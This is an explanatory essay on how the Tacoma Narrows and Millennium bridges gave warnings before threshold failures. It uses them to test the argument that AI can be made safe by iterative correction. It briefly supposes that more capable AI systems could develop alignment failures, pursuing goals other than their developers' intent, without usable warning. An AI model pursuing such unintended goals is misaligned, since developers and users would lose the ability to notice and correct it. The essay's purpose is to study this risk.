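# Visible warnings before threshold failures, in bridges and in AI systems

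## The two bridges and the argument drawn from them

Some structures respond little to wind, load or crowds until these pass a certain value, called a threshold, and then behave in a different way, not just more strongly. The two best-known bridges to have crossed a threshold are probably the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which fell in 1940 and was scrapped, and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed under its first crowds in 2000 and reopened after a repair. Both moved visibly before anyone fully understood why. They are relevant to whether developers can make AI systems safe by using them, noticing faults and correcting them, or whether some failures will arrive without a usable warning.

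Workmen finishing the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in May 1940 noticed that it rose and fell in waves, and the motion continued after the bridge opened in July. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, a wind of 4 miles per hour could start the roadway bouncing, and waves of 1 to 5 feet were common that summer. On 7 November, in a wind of roughly 40 miles per hour, the deck suddenly began to twist. Within the hour a 600-foot section of the roadway had dropped into the water, and the rest of the centre span soon followed.

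The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Whenever a large crowd crossed, it swayed sideways enough that people held on to the balustrades. The sway died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, reports that up to 2,000 people were on it at a time. The bridge closed on 12 June. Arup found that the walkers caused the sway and designed shock absorbers to suppress it, and the bridge reopened in February 2002, according to London Museum's *London’s Millennium Bridge*.

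### Damping, mode and threshold

A playground swing comes to rest after the child stops pumping because friction and air resistance take a little energy out of every pass. This loss is called damping. Engineers often state it as a percentage of critical damping, the amount at which a disturbed structure would return to its resting position without swinging past it. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) gave the London bridge's measured damping as only about 1% of critical. At that level each swing is about 6% smaller than the one before, so a sway takes around eleven swings to halve. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reported that the repair aimed for more than 20% of critical. At 20%, each swing is less than a third the size of the last.

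A bridge deck can move in many patterns, such as heaving up and down, swaying sideways or twisting about its centre line. Each pattern is called a mode and has its own frequency and damping. The slowest sideways mode of the Millennium Bridge's centre span takes about two seconds per cycle (0.49 Hz). On opening day the bridge swayed sideways far more than its designers had expected, while its vertical motion stayed within the range they had predicted. So an engineer who sees a deck behaving well or badly in one mode has not learned much about the others.

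A moving bridge deck changes how wind flows past it or how people on it step to keep their balance. If the resulting force acts in the direction the deck is already moving, it adds energy to each swing. When the force adds more energy than damping removes, net damping is negative and the motion grows.

Arup's tests showed that the average sideways force from one pedestrian was proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck, F = K × V, where K is a constant. Ordinary damping is also a force proportional to velocity, but it acts against the motion. In the simplest version, n walkers therefore cancel an amount nK of the bridge's damping c, and the sway starts to grow once n exceeds the threshold c/K. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) gives this threshold as about 165 people for the Millennium Bridge. Shock absorbers were a sensible repair because the threshold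 rises in proportion to the damping, so going from 1% to 20% of critical damping raises it about twentyfold.

A course note on Tacoma from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same balance for wind. If b is the damping of the bridge and a is the wind's contribution, which depends on wind speed, the size of the swings changes with time t as e^((a − b)t/2). The swings shrink while a is smaller than b and grow exponentially once a is larger, so near the threshold a small change in conditions can turn shrinking swings into growing ones. If a deck loses 6% of its swing each cycle and the wind puts back 5%, any disturbance dies away. If the wind puts back 7%, the swing doubles in about 70 cycles. That takes about six minutes at five seconds a cycle, the pace of the twisting that WSDOT describes at Tacoma.

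*Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2004) argues that negative damping caused the collapse, not resonance, the explanation many readers will have learned in a physics class. In resonance, the wind delivers pulses that match the bridge's natural frequency. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* recounts how later authors rejected that explanation, though engineers still disagree about parts of the story. Resonance can give a warning because the response usually builds up as the two frequencies get closer. Negative damping needs no rhythm in the wind or in the crowd, and below the threshold the affected mode can look perfectly healthy because its damping, though reduced, is still positive. The Arup engineers found no sign of the effect below the critical number of walkers, and concluded that good behaviour under lighter crowds was no guide to what the bridge would do under heavier ones.

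### The hopeful argument and the opposite reading

Iterative correction means making a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong, fixing that and repeating. It has a very good record. Even *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay that doubts the method will be enough for advanced AI, credits it with almost all technological progress. With the London bridge as the model, the hopeful argument about AI runs like this:

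1. Systems that fail at a threshold show it first.
2. The first showing is survivable.
3. People can find the cause and fix it in time.
4. AI failures are like this in the respects that matter.

So people can make AI safe by iterative correction.

The fourth premise replaces crowd size with capability. As developers build more capable systems, some faults may appear only beyond a certain level of capability. The most concerning are alignment failures, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopts a version of the argument's conclusion as company policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

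A failure is survivable for someone if they can still act on what they learned from it. It is also recoverable if the system itself can be repaired and returned to use. The London sway was both. The Tacoma collapse was not recoverable, because the towers, cables and deck were worth only their scrap value, but it was survivable for bridge engineers as a profession. They changed how they designed long spans, and WSDOT notes that the United States government now requires wind-tunnel analysis for any bridge built with federal money.

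The first premise also implies less warning than it seems to. On the London bridge, the visible sway began only when the crowd passed the threshold, and it was useful as a warning only because it stayed small enough for people to leave unharmed. So the premise must mean either that the first crossing of the threshold is mild or that some other sign comes earlier, and these are different claims supported by different evidence.

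The argument also depends on whether its premises are meant to hold in every case or only in most. They can't plausibly hold in every case, and a claim about most cases weakens quickly when several conditions must hold together. If each of the first three premises held in four out of five cases, independently of the others, only about half of all threshold failures would satisfy all three. For bridges, the other half would be expensive and sometimes lethal, but engineers could still study the collapses. Whether the same proportion would be tolerable for AI depends on whether the other half includes failures that nobody could learn from.

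Tacoma supports the opposite reading. A professor of engineering monitored the bridge's motion, tested models in a wind tunnel and recommended remedies, and the state was drafting the contract for one of them when the bridge fell. The people responsible had done much of what an advocate of iterative correction would ask, and they still lost the bridge. On this reading, it is a mistake to take comfort from visible faults in today's AI systems, even when developers take those faults seriously and pay for research into them, because good research can still finish too late.

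This is a counterexample to "always" but not to "usually". The hopeful side can also answer that engineers did learn from the failure, since the bridges that followed were better. That seems right about bridges. It applies to AI only if people can still examine the wreckage after a failure and have time to design a replacement, as engineers could in November 1940.

### Why two famous bridges cannot settle it

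One rescue and one loss are very little data. Even if the two bridges were a random sample of all structures that moved visibly before or during a threshold failure, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that people save would run from about 1% to 99%.

The two bridges were not chosen at random. People remember Tacoma because cameras were running when it fell, and London because a new landmark in a capital city wobbled on its opening day. Even specialists lose track of less publicised cases. Demonstrators made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway sideways in 1975, and someone filmed it, but the Arup engineers found that so little had been published about such cases that practising bridge engineers did not know of the effect. The designers of the 1930s had likewise lost track of the wind failures of the nineteenth century. According to WSDOT, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering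 at Columbia University, wrote a few months after the Tacoma collapse that the profession had "simply" forgotten them.

Choosing cases by their fame also biases the sample. Measuring how well visible motion predicts failure would require counting four groups of structures: those that moved and then failed, those that moved and stood, those that failed without any earlier sign, and those that stayed quiet and stood. Both famous bridges moved visibly, so they cannot show how many failures come with no visible sign, which is the number the first premise depends on. They also cannot show how often visible motion is harmless. When the deck at Tacoma started to bounce, the state's engineers contacted its designer, Leon Moisseiff, who admitted that two of his other recent bridges, including the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, were making similar movements on a much smaller scale. Both of those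 bridges outlasted the Tacoma bridge by decades. An engineer who treated every bouncing deck as doomed would have been wrong about those two, which makes it a little easier to understand why the state's engineers told the newspapers that the bounce was normal.

The two cases differ in too many ways for a comparison of their outcomes to isolate one cause. The energy in London came from people, who could stop walking, while at Tacoma it came from the wind, which nobody could stop. The London bridge swayed in the same modes that needed fixing, whereas the Tacoma deck moved up and down for months and then broke up while twisting. Any of these differences might explain why one bridge survived, regardless of how skilful or diligent its engineers were.

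### Five tests for a useful warning

It is more useful to analyse the two bridge cases in detail. A warning here means an observable departure from expected behaviour that comes before a failure and leads an informed observer to think that failure more likely. A warning helps only if five questions about it have favourable answers.

1. **Did anyone see the warning?** It is not enough that the departure was observable in principle. Somebody had to notice it and recognise it as a departure, not file it under normal behaviour.
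2. **Did it point to the failure that came?** Trouble in one mode may send engineers to work on that mode while the danger lies in another.
3. **Was there enough lead time?** Lead time runs from the first warning to the failure. What counts as enough depends on how long it takes to diagnose the fault, agree on a remedy, pay for it and install it. Six months is plenty for tightening a bolt and may be far too little for rebuilding a deck.
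4. **Was it survivable, and for whom?** The answer can differ for the people on the bridge, for the structure, for the profession and for society at large.
5. **Did people find the cause and make the fix?** Both halves count. A correct diagnosis still in a drawer has not made anything safer, and a repair that removes the symptom may leave the cause where it was.

The questions about seeing the warning and about what it pointed to cover the premise that systems show signs of failing before they fail. The question about survivability corresponds to a separate premise, and the questions about lead time and the fix together cover the claim that people can correct the fault in time. Checking the premise that AI failures resemble these engineering cases requires asking the same five questions about AI systems.

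People can notice a harmless early warning of the right danger, with time to act, and still fail to prevent the damage. Suppose a worn cable behind a kitchen wall overheats one night and starts to smoulder, and the smoke alarm wakes the family. The smoke is an early stage of the fire that the cable will eventually start. The smouldering stops by itself, nobody is hurt, and the family has a month to call an electrician before the fire. But they find no flames, blame the toaster and go back to bed, so the cable is not repaired and eventually sets the wall alight. If they had also taken the battery out of the alarm to get some sleep, it could not have warned them the next time.

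## The warning at Tacoma Narrows and the failure it did not show

The engineers at Tacoma Narrows noticed at once that the deck was moving up and down. They treated this warning as a fault in the bridge and spent six months looking for a cure. But the deck broke while twisting, which it had not done during those months, and much of what the engineers had learned about the vertical motion was little help with the twisting.

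### From May to November 1940

Engineers and workmen first noticed the waves in the first week of May. According to WSDOT's *"Galloping Gertie" collapses November 7, 1940*, some workmen chewed lemons to ward off seasickness, and some expected the bridge to fall within months. F. S. Heffernan, whose company supplied the sand and gravel, offered to bet that it would not last a year. That month the engineers installed four hydraulic jacks at the towers as shock absorbers, but they made no noticeable difference.

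The Toll Bridge Authority, the state agency in charge of the bridge, then hired F. Bert Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, to run the wind-tunnel tests. He and his students built a model of the whole bridge and an 8-foot model of a section of the deck at a scale of 1:20. WSDOT says the whole-bridge model was 54 feet long at a scale of 1:200, but one of those figures must be wrong, since a model of the 5,000-foot bridge at that scale would be 25 feet long. The studies cost $14,500, about 0.2% of the price of the bridge.

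Farquharson also recorded the wind speed and the size and shape of the waves on the real deck. According to *Instability of modes in a partially hinged rectangular plate* (2016), the project engineer, L. R. Durkee, wrote a few days before the collapse that seven different motions had been "definitely identified" on the main span and reproduced on the model.

In October, while the tests continued, engineers tied the side spans down with steel cables about an inch and a half thick. According to WSDOT, diagonal ties between the main cables and the deck at midspan were added the same month. The tie-down cables steadied the side spans but had no effect on the centre span. One of these cables broke in a high wind on 1 November, and workmen began repairing it.

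Farquharson finished his studies on 2 November, after interruptions for defence research. He named the solid steel girders along the edges of the deck as the probable cause. He proposed either cutting holes in the girders to let the wind through or covering them with curved steel deflectors to guide the wind around them, and the Authority chose the deflectors.

On 6 November Farquharson, Durkee and the state's bridge engineer, Clark Eldridge, agreed to install deflectors first on the south side of the centre span. On 7 November Eldridge was preparing sketches and getting prices for steel. The engineers expected to install enough deflectors within 10 days to make the bridge significantly more stable in a south wind, to finish the south side of the centre span in two weeks, and to finish the whole bridge in 45 days.

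### The last morning

WSDOT gives this sequence for 7 November:

- 7:30 a.m. The wind was blowing at 38 miles per hour, and the deck was moving in several waves, 2 to 5 feet high.
- 8:30. Eldridge drove across. The centre span was making its familiar waves, smaller than on other days, and he went back to his office a mile away.
- 9:30. Farquharson arrived and began filming. Engineers measured the wind near the east end at 42 miles per hour, but fishermen near the west end reported that it was substantially stronger there.
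- Just before 10:00. A delivery van drove onto the bridge, followed by Leonard Coatsworth, a newspaper editor with his daughter's dog in the back seat.
- 10:03. The roadway began to twist, slightly at first.
- 10:07. The deck was tilting by up to 45 degrees, first one way and then the other, with one edge up to 28 feet above the other.
- About 10:30. A large piece of concrete fell from the centre span. At some point in the hour the wind also dropped for a short time and the span steadied itself.
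- 10:55. Farquharson, who still believed that the bridge would settle down, went out to Coatsworth's car to rescue the dog, which bit him.
- 11:02. A 600-foot section of the roadway broke free and fell into the water.
- 11:10. The rest of the centre span had gone.

Kenneth Arkin, the chairman of the Toll Bridge Authority, was measuring the waves through a surveyor's transit when his targets at midspan disappeared. Until then the deck had been vibrating up and down in eight or nine segments, about 36 times a minute, with about 3 feet between crest and trough. Now its two halves rotated in opposite directions about a still point at midspan, at first 14 times a minute and later 12. *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000) reproduces a description of this change as happening "without any intermediate stages". That seems to describe the change of pattern,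 but the twist then took about four minutes to reach its full size, according to WSDOT's timings.

### Six months for one motion, an hour for the other

The lead time at Tacoma depends on which motion counts as the warning. The vertical waves began six months before the collapse, but the twisting began only 59 minutes before it. *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (Berchio, Ferrero and Gazzola, 2015) quotes the official inquiry's finding that nobody had recorded any twisting before 10:00 on the morning of the collapse.

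An hour was enough time to stop traffic and get people off the deck, but not to repair the bridge. The fastest remedy Eldridge was considering would have taken ten days.

The vertical waves gave the longer warning, but they may never have damaged the bridge. The Federal Works Agency, an arm of the United States government, appointed three engineers to investigate the collapse, and they delivered their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the following March. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, an article in the engineering magazine STRUCTURE, reprints the report's fifteen conclusions. One is that the waves had at times put high stresses on the girders, but that there was no evidence they caused structural damage.

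Two other signs might have extended the shorter lead time. Several days before the collapse, the only person watching the bridge during a midnight storm reported that it was behaving as it never had before. Fuller and colleagues think this storm probably weakened the bracing under the deck, which nobody suspected at the time. Photographs from 9:30 on the last morning also show the diagonal ties at midspan alternately going slack. Both signs are easier to interpret now than they were then. The witness to the storm had no obvious way to tell whether the bridge was in a new kind of danger or only bouncing more than usual.

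### Why the bounce was a poor guide

The height of the deck's waves depended very little on the strength of the wind, so it was a poor gauge of danger. A second article in STRUCTURE reports that the deck sometimes moved 48 inches in a wind of 3 to 4 miles per hour and at other times stood still in a wind of 35. A stronger wind tended to make the deck vibrate faster, in more and shorter waves, but not in higher ones.

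Surviving a storm was also poor evidence that the bridge was safe. WSDOT reports that the bridge stayed steady that autumn in winds of more than 50 miles per hour. An engineer could reasonably have taken this as proof that it had some margin, but it then failed in a measured wind of about 42 miles per hour.

Fuller and colleagues instead report that the wind of 7 November was the strongest the bridge had faced. The two accounts may rely on different measurements, such as gusts rather than steady winds, or readings from different places. If WSDOT is right, wind speed alone does not explain the collapse, and something else had changed, perhaps the wind's direction or the condition of the ties at midspan. In either case, the fact that the bridge had stood for four months would be weak evidence that it was safe.

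The vertical waves were also misleading because they always stopped growing. Fuller and colleagues explain that the damping of every vertical mode increased as the waves grew. The largest wave they report was about 5 feet from crest to trough. But the damping of one twisting mode became negative at large sizes, so the twist kept growing until the structure broke. A careful observer who had watched the deck for months would have concluded that its motion always levelled off at a few feet, because every motion anyone had yet seen on it did.

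Eldridge testified that the waves that morning were considerably smaller than on many earlier occasions, but Fuller and colleagues call them larger than usual. Both descriptions could be correct if the waves were large for a pattern of eight or nine segments but smaller than the biggest waves in simpler patterns. If so, the number of waves may have been a better sign of danger than their height, because the deck could look calmer than usual while vibrating in a more dangerous pattern.

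### How the up-and-down motion became a twist

The 1941 board thought it "reasonably certain" that the first part to fail was a cable band at midspan, a steel collar that connected the north main cable to the deck through diagonal ties. The collar had held the two halves of the cable at equal lengths, but once it slipped, the cable could slide back and forth, lengthening one half and shortening the other. The north edge of the deck could then sink on one side of midspan while rising on the other, as it did in the twist that people saw.

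Tight ties at midspan tend to restrain this twisting, according to Fuller and colleagues, so a repair meant to reduce the bounce may also have been suppressing the twist. How much this explains depends on when the engineers fitted the ties. Fuller and colleagues list the diagonal ties among the measures taken before the bridge opened in July, in which case they could have restrained the twist all summer. If the engineers fitted them only in October, as WSDOT says, something else must have kept the deck from twisting until then.

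The slipped band explains how a twist could start, and it then grew because of negative damping. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* reports that wind-tunnel tests after the collapse found a critical wind speed at which the damping of the twist changed from positive to negative. Above that speed, the damping became steadily more negative.

Some mathematicians think that the vertical waves could have produced the twist without a broken part. A child standing on a swing can drive it forwards and backwards by bending and straightening the knees, although that effort is up and down. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, propose a similar transfer in the bridge. They calculate a regular vertical wave and ask what it does to a very small twist θ. In its simplest form, their equation for the twist is

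θ″ + a(t)θ = 0,

where θ″ is the acceleration of the twist and a(t) is the stiffness that resists it. On a still deck a(t) is constant, and a small twist stays small. When the deck is moving in waves, they stretch and relax the cables, so a(t) rises and falls in time with them. At some combinations of wave size and rhythm, each cycle leaves the twist a little larger than before.

Arioli and Gazzola prove that small enough waves leave the deck stable in this sense. They then use a computer to find the size at which each wave pattern becomes unstable, which is about 10 metres from crest to trough for the second pattern and 3.8 metres for the ninth. The speed at which a twist grows differs even more. At one energy level in their results, a twist doubles in about ten minutes when the deck is moving in the eighth pattern and in about three seconds when it is moving in the ninth. This could explain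 how the bridge withstood larger waves in simpler patterns and then failed in smaller ones.

The wave sizes do not fit well, though. Arioli and Gazzola say that their thresholds match waves of about 4 metres on the day of the collapse, but Fuller and colleagues put the waves at about 3 feet, less than 1 metre. Arioli and Gazzola's calculation also leaves out the wind and all damping. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* objects more generally to explanations of this kind because all suspension bridges have such nonlinear behaviour, yet most stay stable in stronger winds.

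The slipped band has better physical evidence, because it broke hundreds of wires in the north cable as it slid. The broken wires show that the band slipped, but they don't show whether it slipped before the twist began. STRUCTURE's second article still describes the reason for the change of mode as "not well understood".

The dispute matters to anyone designing a better warning. If the band started the twist, inspectors should have been checking the fittings at midspan. If the wind speed was decisive, they needed a wind gauge and a set speed at which to close the bridge. *On the variation of longitudinal and torsional frequencies* (2016) describes another threshold, in the energy of the moving structure. Watching for it would have meant tracking the pattern of the waves as well as their height. In 1940 nobody had a tested theory for deciding which of these to watch.

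### What the model showed

Before the bridge collapsed, Farquharson saw his model sometimes twist in the wind tunnel. VICE's *The Strangest, Most Spectacular Bridge Collapse (And How We Got It Wrong)* adds that this happened in stronger winds. After the collapse, he told reporters that he and his colleagues had said that if the real bridge ever moved like that, "it would be the end of the bridge". Hindsight may have made this memory sharper than the original judgement, but it is still good evidence that someone close to the decisions had seen the kind of failure that later destroyed the bridge and understood what it would mean.

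This is encouraging for small-scale tests. The model had already reproduced the seven motions engineers had identified on the bridge, which was a reason to trust it when it produced one they had not yet identified there. It also let Farquharson watch the dangerous motion repeatedly without putting anyone at risk. The tests ended on 2 November, so he had seen the twist at least five days, and possibly weeks, before it appeared on the real deck.

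A model that occasionally twists shows only that the full-size bridge might twist, not when. The comparison also depends on the model having the same weaknesses as the bridge. If the 1941 board was right, the trigger was a collar that slipped after months of motion and perhaps a damaging storm. An undamaged model could show how the deck would move after such a slip, but not when the real collar would slip.

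Farquharson's own behaviour suggests how hard it is to apply a laboratory result to a real structure. He knew from his test what the twist meant, but when the deck began to twist, he still expected the bridge to recover. "I thought she would be able to fight it out," VICE quotes him as saying. He stayed near the east tower filming, and shortly before the collapse he walked back out for the dog.

He and the Authority could have agreed in advance how to respond to a result like this, for example by closing the bridge in any strong crosswind until the deflectors were in place. Closing it would have required no steel and no settled theory of the cause. It would not have saved the deck, but it would have kept Coatsworth and the people in the van off it that morning.

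### How officials read the bounce

The state's engineers called the bounce normal, but they were also paying for Farquharson's studies and installing cables. They treated the bounce as a comfort problem that they ought to fix but that endangered nobody.

Eldridge argued that the bounce was safe in a local newspaper of September 1940, which Fuller and colleagues reprint. The bridge's designers had allowed for temperature changes to raise or lower the centre span by 10 feet or more, so he reasoned that the deck could easily take a four-foot bounce. As far as the 1941 board could tell, he was right about the strain from the bounce. The board also agreed that the bridge was well designed for static forces, meaning steady loads such as its own weight, but it concluded that the usual criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to moving ones. Eldridge had shown that the deck could safely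 bend that far, but not how it might move next.

He was also wrong about the cause. He thought a puff of wind had pushed the centre span sideways, which drew the towers together and lifted the side spans, and that the swing back had sent a wave along the deck. His explanation fits how the profession thought about wind. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* quotes the bridge historian David Billington, who found "almost no recognition" among suspension bridge engineers of the period that wind caused vertical movement.

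The bounce also drew sightseers, and toll revenue exceeded expectations. A newspaper editorial in August joked that the toll was for the crossing only and the bounce was free. The Authority hoped to replace its insurance policies with cheaper ones. A local bank put up a billboard claiming to be as secure as the Narrows Bridge, and took it down within hours of the collapse. People had seen the deck bounce so often without harm that they came to think it was supposed to, a process sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

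Some people did object. David Glenn, a field engineer for the Public Works Administration, the federal agency that financed much of the project, said a year later that he had reported faults in the design and refused to recommend accepting the bridge. David Steinman, another leading bridge designer, wrote in 1954 that he had offered the Tacoma engineers his findings and been told they did not need his help. Both men spoke after the collapse, and each man's story makes him look good. Glenn's is a little more credible because telling it harmed him. According to VICE, the agency fired him two weeks after his story made headlines.

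### Would the deflectors have worked?

Eldridge and Farquharson were optimistic on the eve of the collapse. If they were right, the bridge would have been safe within ten days, at least against a wind from the south. The wind on 7 November, when the bridge fell, came from the southwest.

The 1941 board was much less hopeful. It called the repairs a "rational effort" to control the motion and noted that engineers had also been considering stays from the tower tops to the deck, which would have made the bridge more rigid. But the board doubted that such measures could have made up for the bridge's extreme flexibility.

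It found the evidence inconclusive on whether streamlining the deck with deflectors would have affected the vertical waves at all, and some evidence that streamlining would have made the deck less stable against twisting. In the worst case, the deflectors would have calmed the vertical motion that everyone could see and made the destructive twisting more likely. The bridge would have seemed fixed, and the Authority would have had good reason to let more traffic onto it.

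Farquharson's other proposed remedy, cutting holes in the girders, looks better in hindsight. Fuller and colleagues report later wind-tunnel tests in which holes would have made the original bridge more stable. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* describes computer simulations in which perforated sides raised the critical wind speed several times over. Fuller and colleagues also say that the plan in November 1940 was to cut holes, but WSDOT and Oleson (2016), in *Benchmarks*, both say that the state had chosen deflectors. The Authority had none of these results when it made its choice. It had Farquharson's report, which offered both options, and it was trying to stop the deck's visible bouncing.

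### The five tests

Tacoma produced three separate warnings, and they score differently.

| Question | Vertical waves of the deck | Twisting of the model | Twisting of the deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone see it? | Yes, from the first week of May | Yes, Farquharson did | Yes, at once |
| Did it point to the failure that came? | Poorly; it was in a different mode | Yes | Yes |
| Was there enough lead time? | Six months, possibly enough | At least five days, too short if that was all | 59 minutes, enough only to clear the deck |
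| Was it survivable? | Yes, for people and bridge | Yes | For the people, but not for the bridge |
| Did people find the cause and make the fix? | A partial diagnosis and no effective fix | No fix aimed at the twist | No time for one |

The six months is the least certain entry. Diagnosis took all but five days of it. If the deflectors would have worked, Farquharson needed to finish only about ten days sooner, and the interruptions for defence research may be why the state lost its bridge. If the board was right that the deck was far too flexible, the bridge needed a much stiffer structure, and ten days would have made no difference, because the original had taken 19 months to build. The same warning can leave enough time for one repair and far too little for another, and in May nobody could tell which repair the bridge would need.

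Luck also helped people survive. Oleson reports that everyone on the bridge escaped and that Coatsworth's dog was the only death. Only two vehicles were on the centre span when it began to twist, and the deck held together for an hour while the people crawled off. If the deck had broken at 10:07, when the twisting was already at full size, they would probably have died.

Farquharson was partly right about the cause. He suspected the solid girders, and later work on the airflow around them supports him. But he and the state were choosing a remedy for the vertical waves, even though he had already seen his model twist. The state eventually built a new bridge, which opened in October 1950 with a wider deck and open trusses 33 feet deep in place of the 8-foot girders.

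## The Millennium Bridge and what "survivable" means

The Millennium Bridge in London began to sway within minutes of its first large crowd stepping on, so its engineers did not get months of warning. Everyone walked off, and the bridge is still in use. How reassuring this is depends on what kept the sway small and on who could still act afterwards.

### The opening weekend, the tests and the repair

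On Saturday 10 June 2000, more than 1,000 people gathered on the south half of the bridge for the opening ceremony and set off behind a band. The deck began to sway almost at once. Bridge design & Engineering's *Millennium Bridge to close after only two days* (2000) reported that the bridge had to shut for ten minutes, and that early explanations included high winds as well as the crowd. Up to 100,000 people crossed that day, according to Ingenia, and at the busiest times the deck held 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre.

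Arup's *Millennium Bridge, London* puts the movement at 100 millimetres to either side. Taylor, whose company made the shock absorbers for the repair, gives the peak sideways acceleration as 0.25 g, a quarter of gravity, in *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge*. To someone trying to walk, that is roughly like a floor tipping 14 degrees one way and then the other every second or two.

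On Sunday staff let fewer people on at a time, but the shaking kept coming back, and on Monday 12 June the bridge closed. Nobody yet knew how many people it took to start the shaking, so any limit was a guess. Taylor reports that the owner ruled out restricting numbers even as a stopgap.

On 28 June, 16 days after the closure, Tony Fitzpatrick of Arup told a press conference that the walkers had caused the sway. Arup and two universities then measured how people walk on moving platforms. In July, Arup began testing crowds on the bridge, starting with 100 people.

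The most revealing test was on the north span, which is the shortest of the three and has room for perhaps 700 people. Volunteers walked back and forth at the pace most likely to excite the span's sideways mode, while the engineers added more people in stages. Newland, who advised the trust that had paid for most of the bridge, reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking. Then it grew so violently that the engineers had to stop the test, when the acceleration was about a third of the opening-day peak.

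Arup fitted 37 fluid-filled shock absorbers, most of them under the deck. It also added more than 50 heavy weights on springs, most of them as a precaution against vertical bouncing.

Taylor reprints an early newspaper headline that gave the cost of the repair as £2 million and the reopening as no earlier than spring, but the work took longer. In January 2002 the engineers tested the repaired bridge with 700 people, and a few days before the final test a storm brought gusts of 120 kilometres per hour. On 30 January a crowd of 2,000, many of them office workers on their way home, crossed the bridge while rescue boats waited downstream. The peak acceleration was 0.006 g, about a fortieth of what it had been before the repair. The bridge reopened on 22 February 2002, 20 months after it closed.

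### How a crowd drives a sway without meaning to

When two people walk side by side as mirror images, one landing on the left foot as the other lands on the right, their sideways pushes cancel on a still deck. If the deck slides to the left while their feet are planted, one walker's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) shows that the leftover force usually points the way the deck is already moving. A crowd can therefore add energy to a sway even if the walkers don't synchronise their steps.

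The original explanation, from Arup's engineers, was that people found it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, so their steps gradually lined up and pushed together. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) turned this idea into a mathematical model, which became a standard example of how separate rhythms can lock together.

Four days after the bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the wobble had little to do with walking in step and compared it to several people standing up at once in a small boat. The Royal Society's *Scientist solves first day wobbles for Millennium Bridge* (2008) describes a later challenge to the walking-in-step explanation by John Macdonald of the University of Bristol. Feldman (2010), in *London bridge's wobble and sway*, wondered whether physics teachers were about to pass on a neat but wrong explanation,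 as they had with Tacoma.

Belykh and colleagues tested the two explanations by adding simulated walkers to a simulated bridge one at a time. They used three models of walking, including one in which people fall into step very easily. In every case the sway began to grow rapidly when net damping reached zero, and the walkers fell into step only afterwards, if at all. This is good evidence about the order of events, although it depends on how well the models match real walkers. Film of opening day shows heads and bodies rocking together, but Belykh and colleagues know of none that shows feet landing together.

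The repair worked even though this argument went on for another twenty years. Arup had measured how much force walkers put into a moving deck, and the shock absorbers remove energy whether or not people are in step. The engineers needed a correct measurement of the effect more than a complete account of its cause. A designer who relied only on the first explanation, that a crowd had to fall into step, might have ignored a vibration mode too slow for anyone to walk in time with, and Belykh and colleagues warn that slow modes can be dangerous too.

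### Why the sway was not a collapse

The sway was self-limiting because the crowd supplied energy only while people kept walking. Once the sway grew large enough, many of them stopped or held on to the rails, and the driving force dropped. The sway grows without limit in the simplest of the three models, where walkers never change the timing of their steps, but levels off in the other two, where they do.

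This limit existed because people lose their balance at a sway too small to damage a steel structure, not because anyone had designed it into the bridge. The twisting at Tacoma had no such limit and did not stop for good until the deck collapsed.

Because the walkers could stop at any moment, Arup could also investigate the failure by repeating it on the real bridge, with instruments running and a known number of people walking, whereas Farquharson could repeat the twisting of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge only on a model.

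Arup now calls the movement of the Millennium Bridge "entirely safe", while Taylor calls it hazardous. Both could be right, since the structure was in no apparent danger but people in the dense crowd could have lost their balance and fallen.

A swaying bridge can also kill people by causing panic. Belykh and colleagues list a bridge in Cambodia where swaying frightened a crowd of more than 7,000 during a water festival in 2010, and 456 people died in the stampede. The London crowd was smaller and stayed calm. The force driving the sway would have faded even if people had panicked, but it was partly luck that they didn't.

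### How many people are too many

Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, turn Arup's measurements into a rule for designers. Both worked for Arup. For a span whose sideways motion is greatest in the middle and fades to nothing at the ends, the critical number of walkers is

N = 8π × ζ × f × M / k,

where

- N is the number of people walking on the span when its net damping reaches zero;
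- ζ (zeta) is the damping ratio, the span's own damping as a fraction of critical damping, so that 1% is 0.01;
- f is the frequency of the sideways mode in cycles per second (Hz);
- M is the modal mass in kilograms, which is the mass that effectively takes part in the motion;
- k is the sideways force that an average walker adds for each metre per second of deck velocity, the constant in Arup's F = K × V.

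Low and Burnton take k as 300 newton-seconds per metre. At that value, a walker on a deck moving sideways at 0.1 metres per second pushes it along with an average force of 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3-kilogram bag of flour. Each walker's push is small, but hundreds of people supply it at once.

The formula refines the simpler threshold c/K, where c is the bridge's damping, here equal to 4πζfM. A walker near a pier, where the deck hardly moves, has much less effect than one in the middle of the span. Averaged along the span, a walker's effect is half what it is in the middle, so N walkers cancel the damping when N × k/2 = 4πζfM, which rearranges to the formula.

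For the north span, Strogatz and colleagues use a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.0075. With these figures,

N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73 people.

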